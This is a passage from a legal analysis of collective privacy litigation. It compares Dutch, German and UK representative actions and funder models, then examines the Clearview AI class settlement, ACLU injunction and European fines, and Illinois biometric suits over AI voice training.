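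Every class member must now meet the standing requirement to receive damages. This makes it harder to sue a company that gathers data unlawfully but does not share it, except in state courts such as those of Illinois.

### The European routes

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people give a non-profit organisation a mandate to claim compensation on their behalf, where national law allows it. Countries may also let such organisations take certain actions without a mandate, but Article 80 does not list damages claims among them.

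The *Representative Actions Directive* (2020/1828) requires every EU country to let approved organisations seek both injunctions and compensation for consumers when a company breaks certain laws, including the GDPR and, since 2024, the AI Act. Each country decides whether consumers must opt in to an action or are included unless they opt out. If an organisation's home country has approved it for cross-border actions, courts elsewhere in the EU must accept its standing. According to *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026), a briefing from the Dutch law firm Houthoff, the Netherlands has approved nine such organisations, five of which deal only with privacy.

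| Route | Who sues | Whose claims count | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch opt-out action (WAMCA) | A non-profit organisation | Everyone in the group in the Netherlands who does not leave | The organisation needs enough support, and the GDPR may require a mandate |
| German redress action | An approved consumer organisation | Consumers who register | The claims must be essentially the same |
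| Assigned claims | A company to which people transfer their claims | Those who transfer them | The court must be able to handle the bundle |
| Separate suits | Each person | Only their own | Cost, and the risk of paying the other side's |

The Dutch law, WAMCA, has allowed organisations to claim damages since 2020. Leiser cites a count of 89 Dutch collective actions from 2020 to 2023. By mid-2023, only nine of the registered cases concerned privacy.

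It is unclear whether the Dutch law is compatible with the GDPR. In a case against Amazon, a Rotterdam court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the word "mandate" in Article 80 rules out damages claims on behalf of people who never instructed the organisation bringing them. In its questions, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland* (2025), the court notes that people can opt out once after it appoints a representative and again if the parties settle. The case was still pending in August 2026.

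*Towards Collective Redress for Data Harms under the GDPR*, by the Amsterdam legal scholars Episcopo, van Duin and Jonkers, argues that opt-out claims are lawful. The GDPR does not specify what form a mandate must take, and the 2020 directive accepts that consumers can express a wish to be represented "explicitly or tacitly", so staying in the group could count as a mandate. But the GDPR's preamble says organisations may not be allowed to claim compensation without a mandate, and it is odd to say that someone who has never heard of a case has given instructions in it. If the Court accepts these objections, Dutch organisations would have to sign people up, and n in the formula could fall from millions to thousands.

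### Amsterdam and Berlin disagree about individual harm

On October 7, 2025, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on an action by three organisations against TikTok over its use of personal data. The organisations want compensation for financial damage, measured by TikTok's profits or the value of the data, and for emotional harm such as anxiety, anger and stress. Clifford Chance's *Lessons from 2025* explains that the first court had let the financial claims proceed but not the emotional ones, because it thought those depended too much on each person's circumstances.

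The appeal judges reversed this. They reasoned that every user's claim rested on the same alleged violations and facts, so the legal questions were similar enough. According to Houthoff's *Collective action against TikTok* (2025), a court could deal with differences between users by sorting them into categories, such as people who opened an account during the proceedings. Some users may have suffered no emotional harm, but the judges did not consider this a reason to stop the case.

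The ruling only allows the organisations to bring such claims together. No court has yet decided whether TikTok broke the law or what a category would be worth. The judges also postponed deciding jurisdiction over the GDPR claims until the *Amazon* ruling.

The Berlin Court of Appeal took the opposite view on April 30, 2026, when it dismissed a collective action against X as inadmissible because the claims were not similar enough. The Dutch foundation SOMI had sued on behalf of X's users in Germany, seeking at least €750 per user. It sued over X's tracking of users to personalise content and advertising, and over a software bug that allegedly let others connect accounts to phone numbers or email addresses. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) lists eight circumstances that the judges thought each person's damage depended on. The right-hand column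 below is an estimate of whether a court could sort users by these circumstances without asking each person.

| Circumstance | Could records settle it? |
|---|---|
| How long the person lost control of the data | Often |
| Whether they felt fear or distress | No |
| Whether anyone misused the data | Seldom |
| What kind of data it was, and how sensitive | Yes |
| Whether they had already lost control of the same data | Partly, from earlier leaks |
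| How they handled their data, including publishing it themselves | Partly |
| How long and how intensively they used the platform | Yes |
| For minors, their age and maturity | Age, but not maturity |

About half of these would therefore fit the Amsterdam method of sorting people into categories. The others are a more serious problem under the German procedure. The court first decides the common questions and specifies what consumers must show to qualify for payment. An administrator then checks those proofs and distributes the money, but cannot assess anyone's distress. A US court, by contrast, can decide liability for the whole class and leave individual damages for later.

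SOMI had tried to avoid the problem by relying on an "average" user and by asking for a uniform minimum payment that people could supplement with individual suits. The Berlin judges rejected both approaches. They held that German law recognised no such average person, and that a minimum payment followed by individual suits would defeat the purpose of combining claims. The second argument is weak, because most people would probably take the minimum and never sue.

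Other German courts seem to have a typical user in mind. In an individual suit over Meta's tracking of people on other websites, the Dresden appeal court considered €1,500 appropriate for the typical user with a Meta account, according to heise online's *Dresden Court*. A Munich court awarded €750 in a similar case. If courts can use a standard figure in individual suits, it is hard to see why they should not use one in collective suits.

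SOMI could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which had not decided a similar case by July 2026. Even if the Berlin ruling stands, a simpler claim might succeed, because claimants do not need to prove distress to get the €100 that the Federal Court suggested for loss of control. Three weeks after the court suggested that figure, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) sued Meta on behalf of the people affected by the Facebook leak (*Following BGH ruling on Facebook data leak*, 2024). They can join for free, and joining stops their claims from expiring. They lost similar data in the same way, whereas SOMI's case covered years of tracking people who used X in very different ways. Collective claims over AI training, such as the one against Meta, may be more like SOMI's, since some people have posted a great deal and others almost nothing.

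A Milan court admitted an Italian consumer association's action over the same Facebook leak but postponed deciding whether there was any damage until the next stage, according to Legance's *Privacy class actions against major online platforms gain traction in Italy* (2026). This lets the association obtain a ruling on whether Meta broke the law, but the court will still have to address individual harm when it calculates damages.

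### Who speaks for ten million people

An opt-out action binds people who have not chosen the organisation that represents them, so Dutch law requires the organisation to be representative. The Privacy Collective, a Dutch foundation, accused the software companies Oracle and Salesforce of unlawfully collecting the data of ten million internet users. It sued each company for €5 billion, or €500 per user. As evidence of support, it pointed to people who had clicked a "like" button on its website.

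The first court refused the case, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal revived it in 2024 because a "not insignificant number" of people supported it. On July 17, 2026, the Dutch Supreme Court held that this standard was too low. The foundation needs the support of a sufficiently large part of the whole group, and the appeal court should have checked whether the likes were anonymous and whether they came from people in that group. The Supreme Court did not require members or formal registrations. Backing from other organisations can count, and so can a smaller body of supporters who reflect the whole group.

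The Hague Court of Appeal must now re-examine the foundation's support as of the date of its new decision. It must also decide whether the claims for financial damage are similar enough. If the foundation passes, the case returns to Amsterdam, where the court still has to settle the effect of Article 80. The foundation sued in 2020, and after six years no court has considered whether the two companies did anything wrong. Such a claim, even one for €5 billion, will not much deter a company that discounts distant or uncertain costs.

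### Lloyd v Google and its successors

Britain's Supreme Court rejected a uniform minimum award of damages for each person in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). The consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd had sued on behalf of about four million iPhone users whom Google had secretly tracked in 2011 and 2012. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. English procedure allows one person to sue for others with "the same interest", so Lloyd claimed only for the loss of control that all the users shared and left out individual distress.

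The judges unanimously held that the data protection law of the time compensated financial loss or distress, not loss of control alone. They also saw a problem with claiming only for the harm everyone in the group had in common, because some members might have visited just one website with Google's tracking code, and that harm was too slight to compensate. Lloyd could have asked for a declaration that Google had broken the law, after which people could have claimed damages individually. But a declaration brings in no money, so no commercial funder would have paid for it.

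A later case against an AI company failed for a similar reason. A London hospital trust had given DeepMind, which Google owns, the records of about 1.6 million patients for an app that detected kidney injuries. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal refused to let one patient sue on behalf of all of them. The claim was for misuse of private information, a different legal ground that can allow damages for loss of control. But some patients' records contained so little that the minimum claim shared by everyone was again close to nothing. A narrower group might avoid this problem, but defining it would require looking at each patient's circumstances, which the procedure is meant to make unnecessary.

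Claimants have since tried other routes. More than 400 current and former police officers joined one claim after a pension administrator posted their statements to old addresses. The High Court let only 14 continue, because the rest could not show that anyone had opened the envelopes. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal revived the other claims and held that harm need not be serious, but the Supreme Court has agreed to hear an appeal. Each officer had to join individually, so this route does not suit a group of millions.

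The legal academic Liza Lovdahl Gormsen has instead sued Meta under competition law, which has its own opt-out procedure. She argues that Facebook abused its dominance by making users hand over their data. A tribunal has allowed her to claim the value of users' right to control that data, and the trial is due in 2027. Such a claim only works against a dominant company, so it would be of little use against a small AI developer.

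### Funders and assigned claims

People can also transfer their claims to a company that sues in its own name with a funder's money. On May 12, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a bundle of such claims. More than 3,000 buyers of about 70,000 trucks sought some €500 million from a cartel. A&O Shearman's *Mass Claims In Germany* (2026) reports that the judges accepted the model in principle. But if a bundle is too disorganised or varied for a court to handle properly, the claims company must split it into separate cases or lose. Splitting is expensive because German court fees rise more slowly than the sum at stake, so several small cases cost more in fees than one large one.

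This model suits truck buyers better than people whose data has leaked. The buyers' claims averaged more than €150,000 each. If each data-leak claim were worth €100, a claims company would need five million people to transfer their claims to it to reach the same total.

Funders may also want things that claimants do not, such as a quick settlement. The Federal Court held that transfers can be void if the funder can veto settlements, and that a court may order a claims company to disclose its funding agreement if there are concrete signs of such a conflict. In May 2026, an Amsterdam court hearing SOMI's Dutch action against X asked how much money was available and how far SOMI still controlled its own case, because the funding also covered SOMI's other cases in Europe.

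In the German redress action, a funder may take no more than 10 percent of the recovery. A Hamburg action over Meta's tracking has a 9.5 percent fee, according to Particle.news' *Austrian-Backed Collective Action Filed in Hamburg Targeting Meta’s Off‑Platform Tracking*. The action seeks €5,000 for each adult, which would give the funder €475 per person, while an award of €100 would give it €9.50. The cap leaves more money for victims, but it also gives funders a reason to choose cases with high claims per person and leave widespread, minor harm to organisations that can pay for a case themselves.

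### A gap in redress or industrial litigation

Episcopo and her co-authors think Europe needs more collective claims, because regulators lack staff and money, and individuals rarely have enough information or enough at stake to sue alone. When a violation is part of a profitable business model, the company keeps the gains while everyone else bears the harm.

The three scholars also argue that some harm is visible only across a group. Someone refused a loan by a bank's algorithm cannot tell whether it discriminated, but a comparison of thousands of refusals may reveal it. This is a good argument for letting people prove a violation together. It does less to address the Berlin judges' concern about how much each person should receive, because a pattern across thousands of loans can show that the algorithm was biased without showing who would otherwise have got a loan.

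Leiser worries about the opposite problem, called industrial litigation in the paper. Professional organisations can choose the country with the easiest rules and sue over practices that a regulator or court has already accepted, so a company that wins once may never be safe from further claims. Leiser wants clearer rules on harm, more openness about funding, and a way for courts to take earlier decisions into account. Leiser accepts that collective claims are essential and can improve deterrence, but wants to tie them to "demonstrable harm". If that means proof from each person, many claims would become impossible. The paper reports that organisations have sued after losing elsewhere "in certain instances" but gives no count, so it is hard to judge how common the problem is. The Dutch and German rulings of 2026 suggest that courts are already filtering out many such claims.

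This dispute depends on costs that AI may change. Leiser points out that software can now search privacy policies for violations, draft complaints and coordinate claimants across countries. Bavaria's data protection authority received 9,746 complaints and similar reports in 2025, 61 percent more than the year before, and attributed much of the rise to language models. Complaints in Hamburg rose by 62 percent to 4,220. Complaining to a regulator is free and carries no risk, so these figures do not show that damages suits are growing as fast.

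Cheaper drafting could still lower k, the cost of proving each person's harm, enough to make some claims worthwhile even where courts insist on individual proof. How far k can fall depends on whether judges believe the drafted claims. Clyde & Co's *German Federal Court of Justice on GDPR* (2024) describes the thousands of largely identical suits that German courts received after the Facebook leak. An AI system could easily word each claimant's account of distress differently, but a judge who suspected this would have to question the claimants in person, and k would rise again.

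## Clearview AI under lawsuits and under fines

Clearview AI has faced a class action, a civil liberties group's lawsuit, fines, deletion orders, new state laws and a criminal complaint, all over the same practice. Its case therefore allows a more direct comparison of private lawsuits and regulators than Facebook's does. But Clearview is unusually hard to punish because it has little money, has no office in Europe and sells to governments.

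### How the service works

Clearview's software measures each face in the photographs it copies and stores the result as a vector, a list of numbers that represents the face's geometry. To identify someone, a customer uploads a photograph, and the software returns the images with the most similar vectors, with links to the websites they came from. Hamilton points out that those websites may reveal a person's relationships, politics and religion as well as their name.

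Clearview's database has kept growing during the litigation. The class action complaint alleged that the company had copied more than three billion photographs, according to *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a summary by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that represents two objectors to the settlement. By March 2025 the database held more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes a tool the company is developing that could follow a face search with automated research into the person's background and associates.

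### A class action against a company that could not pay

After the *New York Times* published its exposé in January 2020, people sued Clearview in Illinois and New York. A judicial panel sent eleven of the cases to one federal judge in Chicago, Sharon Johnson Coleman. The defendants also included Clearview's founders and one of its customers, the department store chain Macy's. The plaintiffs' lawyers combined the cases into one complaint, with different claims for different states.

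| Group | Main claims | What the claims offered | Shares per person in the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | BIPA | $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, legal fees, an injunction | 10 |
| California | Commercial use of a person's identity, unfair competition, privacy under the state constitution | $750, the company's profits and punitive damages for the identity claim | 5 |
| Virginia | Commercial use of a person's identity, computer crimes | Punitive damages for the identity claim | 5 |
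| New York | Civil rights code | An injunction; the complaint did not specifically ask for fixed or punitive damages | 5 |
| Rest of the United States | Unjust enrichment, a declaration that Clearview broke the law | Usually the money the company unfairly gained | 1 |

The Illinois claims alone were worth far more than the company. If the database contained 10 million people from Illinois, BIPA damages would start at $10 billion, about 44 times Clearview's estimated value of $225 million in January 2024.

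The two sides began negotiating in 2022 with the help of Wayne Andersen, a retired federal judge. The plaintiffs wanted a large cash payment, and the talks collapsed because Clearview could not afford one. Andersen later attested that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. According to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*, the company's reliance on scale also made negotiating harder. Deleting many people's faces would have made Clearview's search much less valuable to the police.

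When talks resumed in 2023, both sides accepted that the class would have to take a share of the company. They agreed on a payment worth 23 percent of Clearview, or $51.75 million at the 2024 valuation. The percentage would shrink if Clearview issued shares to new investors, as the founders' holdings would. If the new shares made up a fifth of the company, for example, the class's 23 percent would become 18.4 percent.

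The class would receive this money if Clearview sold shares to the public, merged or found a buyer. If none of those happened, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the class's stake to an outside investor. Until September 30, 2027, the master could instead demand 17 percent of the revenue Clearview had earned since the court's final approval.

The revenue option was probably worth much less than the stake. For the option to produce $51.75 million, Clearview would have needed about $304 million in revenue in the two and a half years after approval, which seems unlikely for a company valued at $225 million. Hamilton criticized Coleman for not examining the revenue figures, since the option might be the only way for the class to be paid.

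Individual payments would also have been small. If all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States shared $51.75 million, each person in Illinois would get about 71 cents, each person in the other three named states 36 cents, and everyone else 7 cents, before legal fees. If only one person in a hundred shared the money, the payments would be about $71, $36 and $7.

### The eight people who refused

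None of the eight original class representatives accepted the settlement. By then, they and the rest of the class had different lawyers. Their lawyer, Scott Drury, had left the lead firm in September 2022 and tried to take the lead role with him, but Coleman ruled that it belonged to the firm (Biometric Update's *Lead in BIPA class action against Clearview is firm not breakaway attorney*).

The firm said that the representatives' lawyers had variously proposed settling only for an injunction, litigating until Clearview went bankrupt, or suing its customers. Each of these might have deterred other companies more than the settlement did. Bankruptcy would have warned investors in similar startups, although a court might have sold the database to someone else. Suing customers would have reached companies that could pay, such as Macy's, and made others warier of buying such a service. Neither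 bankruptcy nor suing customers offered the class quick payment, however, and this is the lead firm's account of a disagreement with its rivals.

The firm then found four new representatives. The Northern District of Illinois' *Preliminary Order of Approval of Class Action Settlement* lists one each from Illinois, Virginia, California and New York, the four states whose residents would receive extra shares. Coleman gave the settlement final approval in March 2025.

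### Victims as shareholders

*Injury Equity* (Schaack, 2025) calls this arrangement a "future stakes settlement" and presents it as a way for plaintiffs' lawyers to recover something from companies that are effectively judgment-proof. The objectors, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, argued that it gave the class a financial interest in the practice it had sued to stop. An undiluted stake would be worth $230 million if Clearview reached a value of $1 billion by scanning more faces, and would lose $11.5 million if asking for consent reduced the company's value by $50 million.

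A bipartisan coalition of states supported the objectors. They argued that without an injunction, Clearview should at least have to let anyone in the country opt out of its database (Bloomberg Law, *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States*, 2025). They also complained that the class might receive nothing, whereas similar privacy settlements had guaranteed a definite sum.

These arguments did not persuade the appeals judges. At the January 2026 hearing, they had pressed the objectors' lawyer to say what would be fair when the company might go bankrupt (Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal*). In the opinion of July 13, 2026, Hamilton reasoned that giving up the uncertain stake would not guarantee class members a payment. If they won at trial and Clearview went bankrupt, they would have to compete with other unsecured creditors and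 might recover only a small fraction of what they were owed.

Hamilton also thought the moral objection depended on whether Clearview was still breaking the law, and found that the objectors had identified no statute that its current practices clearly violated. Coleman had worried about surveillance and racial inequity but noted that the database had helped solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people. Hamilton concluded that legislators should weigh these harms and benefits, while a court can only ask whether a settlement is fair.

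This is a good reason to let a judge approve such a deal, but it does not make the deal a good deterrent. The founders would give up 23 percent of the company's value however it operated, so the most profitable way of using people's faces would stay the same. The settlement would make them pay for past conduct but give them no new reason to stop. Someone planning a similar company might conclude that the worst likely outcome was losing about a quarter of it years later.

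Hamilton mentioned one of Schaack's suggestions for class members who would rather not depend on Clearview's success. They could sell their shares of the settlement to other members and get their money immediately. This would ease their consciences but would not change the company's incentives.

### Why the settlement failed anyway

The appeals judges also accepted a settlement without an injunction. Only people in Illinois had brought BIPA claims, and Clearview had already accepted an injunction in a separate Illinois case. The claim for the rest of the country was unjust enrichment, which was weak because the photographs Clearview copied were already public and the rules differed from state to state. Clearview was also unlikely to give up its business voluntarily, and a trial might have used up the money it had left.

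The judges rejected the way the settlement divided the money. Paying more to people in the four favored states left less for everyone else, and everyone who approved the ratios of ten, five and one came from a favored state. No representative or lawyer was responsible only for the people who would get one share.

People outside the four states make up about three-quarters of the US population, but if everyone claimed, they would have received about 36 percent of the settlement money. Two shares each instead of one would have raised that to about 53 percent. Hamilton thought the settlement's ratios might be reasonable, since BIPA offers much stronger claims than unjust enrichment, and noted that equal shares would have been unfair to people in Illinois. But without independent negotiation, the court could not tell how much less the weaker claims were worth.

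The court therefore vacated the approval and sent the case back to Coleman. The people outside the four states now need their own representative and lawyer, though not separate ones for each state. The parties may reach another settlement on different terms, but Coleman must then also consider why all eight original representatives refused the first. Public Citizen reports no further step since the July ruling, and there appears to be no new settlement.

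The flaw that undid the settlement did not reduce its deterrent effect, because Clearview would have paid the same amount under any ratio. But correcting it prolongs a case that is nearly seven years old, and delay weakens the threat of liability for a young company that only needs to survive until its next round of investment.

### The ACLU's suit for an injunction

In 2020, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under BIPA in an Illinois state court. Clearview argued that the law violated its right to free speech, but the court disagreed. On May 11, 2022, the two sides ended the case with a consent order, an agreement that a court can enforce. The order created no damages fund for the people in Clearview's database.

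The order bars Clearview from giving most businesses and other private parties nationwide access to its face vectors, according to *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in DAIL, a database of AI lawsuits. For five years, Clearview also may not sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police. Illinois residents can have the company block their faces from searches. Clearview can still sell to the federal government and other states.

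The ACLU settlement changed more of Clearview's conduct than the much larger class action did. A group suing for an injunction does not need a defendant with money or have to divide a fund among people with different claims. Clearview also had less to lose, since it could keep its database and its government customers. Hamilton writes that the company has served only government agencies and their contractors since the settlement "at the latest", so it may have dropped private customers earlier. If so, the order mainly prevented it from taking them back.

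The class action may have helped the ACLU too. Clearview was defending both suits at once, and the prospect of enormous BIPA damages gave it a reason to show that it was limiting its business. The ACLU's injunction then weakened the class's case for a separate injunction, because Clearview had already conceded much of what the class could have asked for.

The order did not restrict sales to government agencies, which have continued to buy the service. Records from the US Bureau of Indian Affairs show that Clearview was running there months before the agency announced that it wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations (Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*).

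### European fines that Clearview has not paid

Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, the GDPR's maximum for a company of its size. In 2023 the French authority added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying an order to stop collecting data on people in France and to delete the data it already had. The Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million.

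Clearview appears to have paid none of these fines. The authorities cannot easily seize its assets because it has no European office, and US courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign governments' fines. Even if the authorities could collect, the fines total far more than Andersen thought the company could pay, so the later ones probably added little deterrence.

A damages award might be easier to collect across borders than a fine. New York, where Clearview is based, lets its courts enforce foreign civil money judgments but not foreign fines. Europeans who won compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR could therefore try to collect it there, although Clearview would probably argue that the European court had no jurisdiction over it. The claimants would first have to prove damage, which may be hard for photographs they had already made public.

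In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some data protection violations crimes, so a conviction could affect executives personally, particularly if they wanted to travel to Europe. But a complaint is only a request for prosecutors to investigate, and they do not appear to have charged anyone.

### The British dispute over jurisdiction

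In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice over its collection of UK residents' images (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)). Clearview challenged the regulator in court, arguing that British data protection law did not apply to a foreign company serving foreign police and security agencies. In 2023 a tribunal agreed that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction.

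The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. Its ruling, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), explains that the GDPR covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring people's behavior. The judges held that monitoring includes automatically collecting and sorting data so that someone can profile a person later, even if no human is watching. The law also applies when the company's customers do the monitoring. The exception for activities outside EU law covers certain activities that countries have reserved to themselves, not a private company's work for foreign governments.

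Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arguments of Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator. The charity argues that only governments can claim state immunity, and that Clearview does not claim it for its own activities. If the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people, they would therefore have to dismiss its appeal without deciding whether its customers' status matters. They do not appear to have ruled yet.

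The enforcement notice probably threatens Clearview more than the fine does. Clearview argues that having to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It may be exaggerating to defeat the order, but the claim is plausible if Clearview cannot tell which of its billions of images show people in Britain. Even if the regulator wins, the case must return to the first tribunal, which has yet to decide Clearview's other objections.

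The settlement of the ACLU's private lawsuit in the United States may have strengthened Clearview's defense against the British regulator. That defense depends on Clearview having only government customers, and the settlement closed most of the private US market to the company.

### What each proceeding has achieved

Clearview did business in Canada only from 2019 to July 2020 and withdrew while Canadian privacy commissioners were investigating it, according to *Federal Court of Appeal remits proposed class action against Clearview AI* (Carolino, 2025). Its withdrawal did not settle what should happen to the images. British Columbia's commissioner ruled against Clearview in 2021, and the company fought the decision until the province's appeal court upheld it in February 2026 (BLG, *Beyond BC*, 2026). A proposed Canadian class action is still at an early stage because, in 2025, an appeal court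 sent back the question of whether to certify it.

| Proceeding | Money collected for victims or the state | Change in conduct | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US class action | None so far | None required by the overturned settlement | Since January 2020, unresolved |
| ACLU suit | No damages sought through a fund | Most private sales barred nationwide, all sales in Illinois barred for five years, opt-out for Illinois residents | About two years |
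| Italian, Greek, French and Dutch fines | Apparently none | No clear sign that Clearview obeyed the orders | Fines issued from 2022 to 2024, still unpaid |
| UK fine and enforcement notice | None while the appeal continues | None so far | More than four years since the fine |
| Canadian investigations | No fine | Withdrawal from the Canadian market | Months for the withdrawal, years for the dispute over images |
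| New US state privacy laws | Not applicable | Wider opt-outs or withdrawal from some states | Varied with each law |

The last row comes from a remark by Hamilton that Clearview had extended its opt-out program beyond Illinois, or stopped doing business in a state, when a new privacy law made this necessary. The examples include California and Virginia, whose privacy laws don't let people sue for damages over this kind of data collection, so public officials enforce those rules. Clearview seems to have obeyed regulators it had reason to fear while ignoring others that had imposed much larger penalties on paper.

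The most likely explanation is that state officials can reach a US company's assets and customers, while European authorities cannot. But the changes also required little of Clearview, because an opt-out helps only people who know about the database and ask to leave it, and most people do neither. Clearview would lose most of its database if it had to get everyone's consent in advance, but neither the lawsuits nor the regulators have yet made it get that consent.

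A California case may test the practice more directly. In *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, the plaintiffs allege that the database violates the state's constitution and its privacy and consumer protection laws. A judge refused Clearview's request to throw out the case on free speech grounds (Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy complaint against Clearview proceeds after motions rejected*). As of July 2025, the court had scheduled a jury trial for March 1, 2027 (Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*). New York may provide another test. Clearview had not extended its opt-out there by July 2026, but the state senate had passed a biometric privacy bill in June.

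## Claims over the data used to train AI

Clearview stores a vector for every face it scans, so the people suing it can identify the data they want deleted. This is harder for people whose data a company used to train a model, because training uses recordings, posts or books to adjust the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and the developer may then delete the originals. Anyone who sues over training must show either that the company broke the law while gathering and processing their data, or that the trained model still contains it.

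### Nine lawsuits over voices

In May 2026 seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed class actions under BIPA against nine companies: Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and the voice software company ElevenLabs. The plaintiffs allege that the companies trained voice models on their recordings without telling them or getting their written consent (Meisel 2026, *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*).

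A recording is not in itself a voiceprint, so the plaintiffs need a theory of how training produces one. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) against Google bases this theory on the company's published research. A program called SoundStream converts a recording into a sequence of codes that capture the details of the sound, including characteristics of the speaker. A second program, AudioLM, learns to predict each code from the ones before it, and training adjusts its parameters until it predicts well. The plaintiffs allege that the parameters of Google's commercial models hold their voiceprints in this way, so that "the biometric data and the product are the same thing".

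Google could use the same research in its defense. AudioLM's developers reported that it could continue a short recording in the speaker's voice even when that speaker was absent from the training data. The model takes the voice from the short recording, so a good imitation does not show that it had stored the person's voice. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about the codes, which Google would have computed for every recording if it trained its products this way. BIPA covers collecting an identifier as well as keeping one, so a voiceprint that existed only briefly during training might be enough.

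The plaintiffs want fixed damages, Google's profits from their voices, a list of its sources, and an order to destroy the models or retrain them without the data. The last demand may be the most threatening. If 10,000 people in Illinois had their voices in the data, Google would owe them $10 million for negligence or $50 million for recklessness or intent. It could easily afford either amount, but retraining several commercial models could cost far more and delay its products. The FTC set a regulatory precedent in 2021 when it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models built with users' photos.

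The plaintiffs seek the higher rate by pointing out that Google had already paid about $100 million over face grouping in Google Photos and $8.75 million over voice and face models of schoolchildren. Google also makes customers who clone a voice record a statement of consent from the speaker. The plaintiffs conclude that Google knew how to comply and chose not to. Alternatively, Google may ask for consent where a product plainly copies one person's voice, and may not have expected the same law to apply to training.

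Musicians have brought similar claims against Google and the song generators Suno and Udio. According to ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*, the law professor Matthew Kugler thinks BIPA could let such plaintiffs avoid the fair use defense, which permits some copying of protected works without permission. *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026), from the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed at least a dozen BIPA suits against AI companies by late May 2026.

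### Does a model hold a voiceprint?

Google and Meta asked the judges in late July to dismiss the suits, according to *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (MediaPost, 2026). They argue that the plaintiffs have no facts showing that anyone used their recordings. The plaintiffs reply that the companies have never disclosed their sources of audio, according to *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors’ AI training suits* (Drecksler, 2026). If the judges accept the companies' argument, the suits will fail because the training data is secret, before discovery can reveal it. The judges do not appear to have ruled yet.

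Google also argues that there is no evidence that it extracted voiceprints or that listeners would recognize any plaintiff in its AI voices. *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, published by Kaamel, a company that sells compliance services, draws a useful distinction between models that transcribe speech, which must identify the words, and models that verify a caller's identity, which must identify the speaker. Pitch or accent alone does not identify anyone, but a combination of measurements linked to one person might.

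An earlier ruling favors the companies. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man without a Facebook account sued over the face signatures Facebook computed from his friends' photos, in which he appeared. The Ninth Circuit held that BIPA did not cover the signatures because they could not identify him. A court could reach the same conclusion about a model's parameters if nobody can use them to identify a particular narrator.

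Courts have considered a similar question in copyright cases, whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it, and two of them reached different answers within a week of each other. A London court held that Stability AI's image model did not store copies of the photographs it was trained on. A Munich court then ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had reproduced song lyrics, because its model had memorized them and users could retrieve them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The rulings concerned different models and different laws, but the Munich test could be adapted to voices by requiring a narrator to show that the model can produce her voice without a sample of it in the prompt.

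The former radio host David Greene comes closer to meeting such a test. He is suing Google in California over a voice in its NotebookLM product that he says copies his own. In October 2026 a judge rejected Google's request to dismiss the case (Coats 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). A jury can listen to both voices in his case, whereas the Illinois plaintiffs must prove what happened inside a training run.

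The companies may also argue that the training took place elsewhere. Illinois laws generally apply only to events that occur primarily and substantially in Illinois. The plaintiffs recorded much of their work there, but Google may have copied it from the internet and processed it in other states. Facebook lost a related argument partly because people were using its product in Illinois. A claim by someone whose publisher put an audiobook online has a weaker connection to the state.

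### Delgado v. Meta

A case against Meta has progressed further than the May suits. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger, sued in 2023 because she believed Meta had made a voiceprint from the messages she dictated and the voice clips she sent. In February 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) let her voiceprint claims proceed. Meta's patents described ways of identifying people by voice, and its privacy notice mentioned recordings that could identify users.

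In May 2026 Judge Susan Illston refused Meta summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Meta argued that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify Delgado. Illston held that the question was whether Meta could use them that way. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Delgado had evidence that Meta linked recordings to accounts and had systems for matching data to users by probability. Illston also rejected the idea that a voiceprint exists only if someone has formally registered their voice, but declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

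Illston left it to a jury to decide whether Meta made a voiceprint, and she refused to let Meta appeal the ruling immediately, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*.

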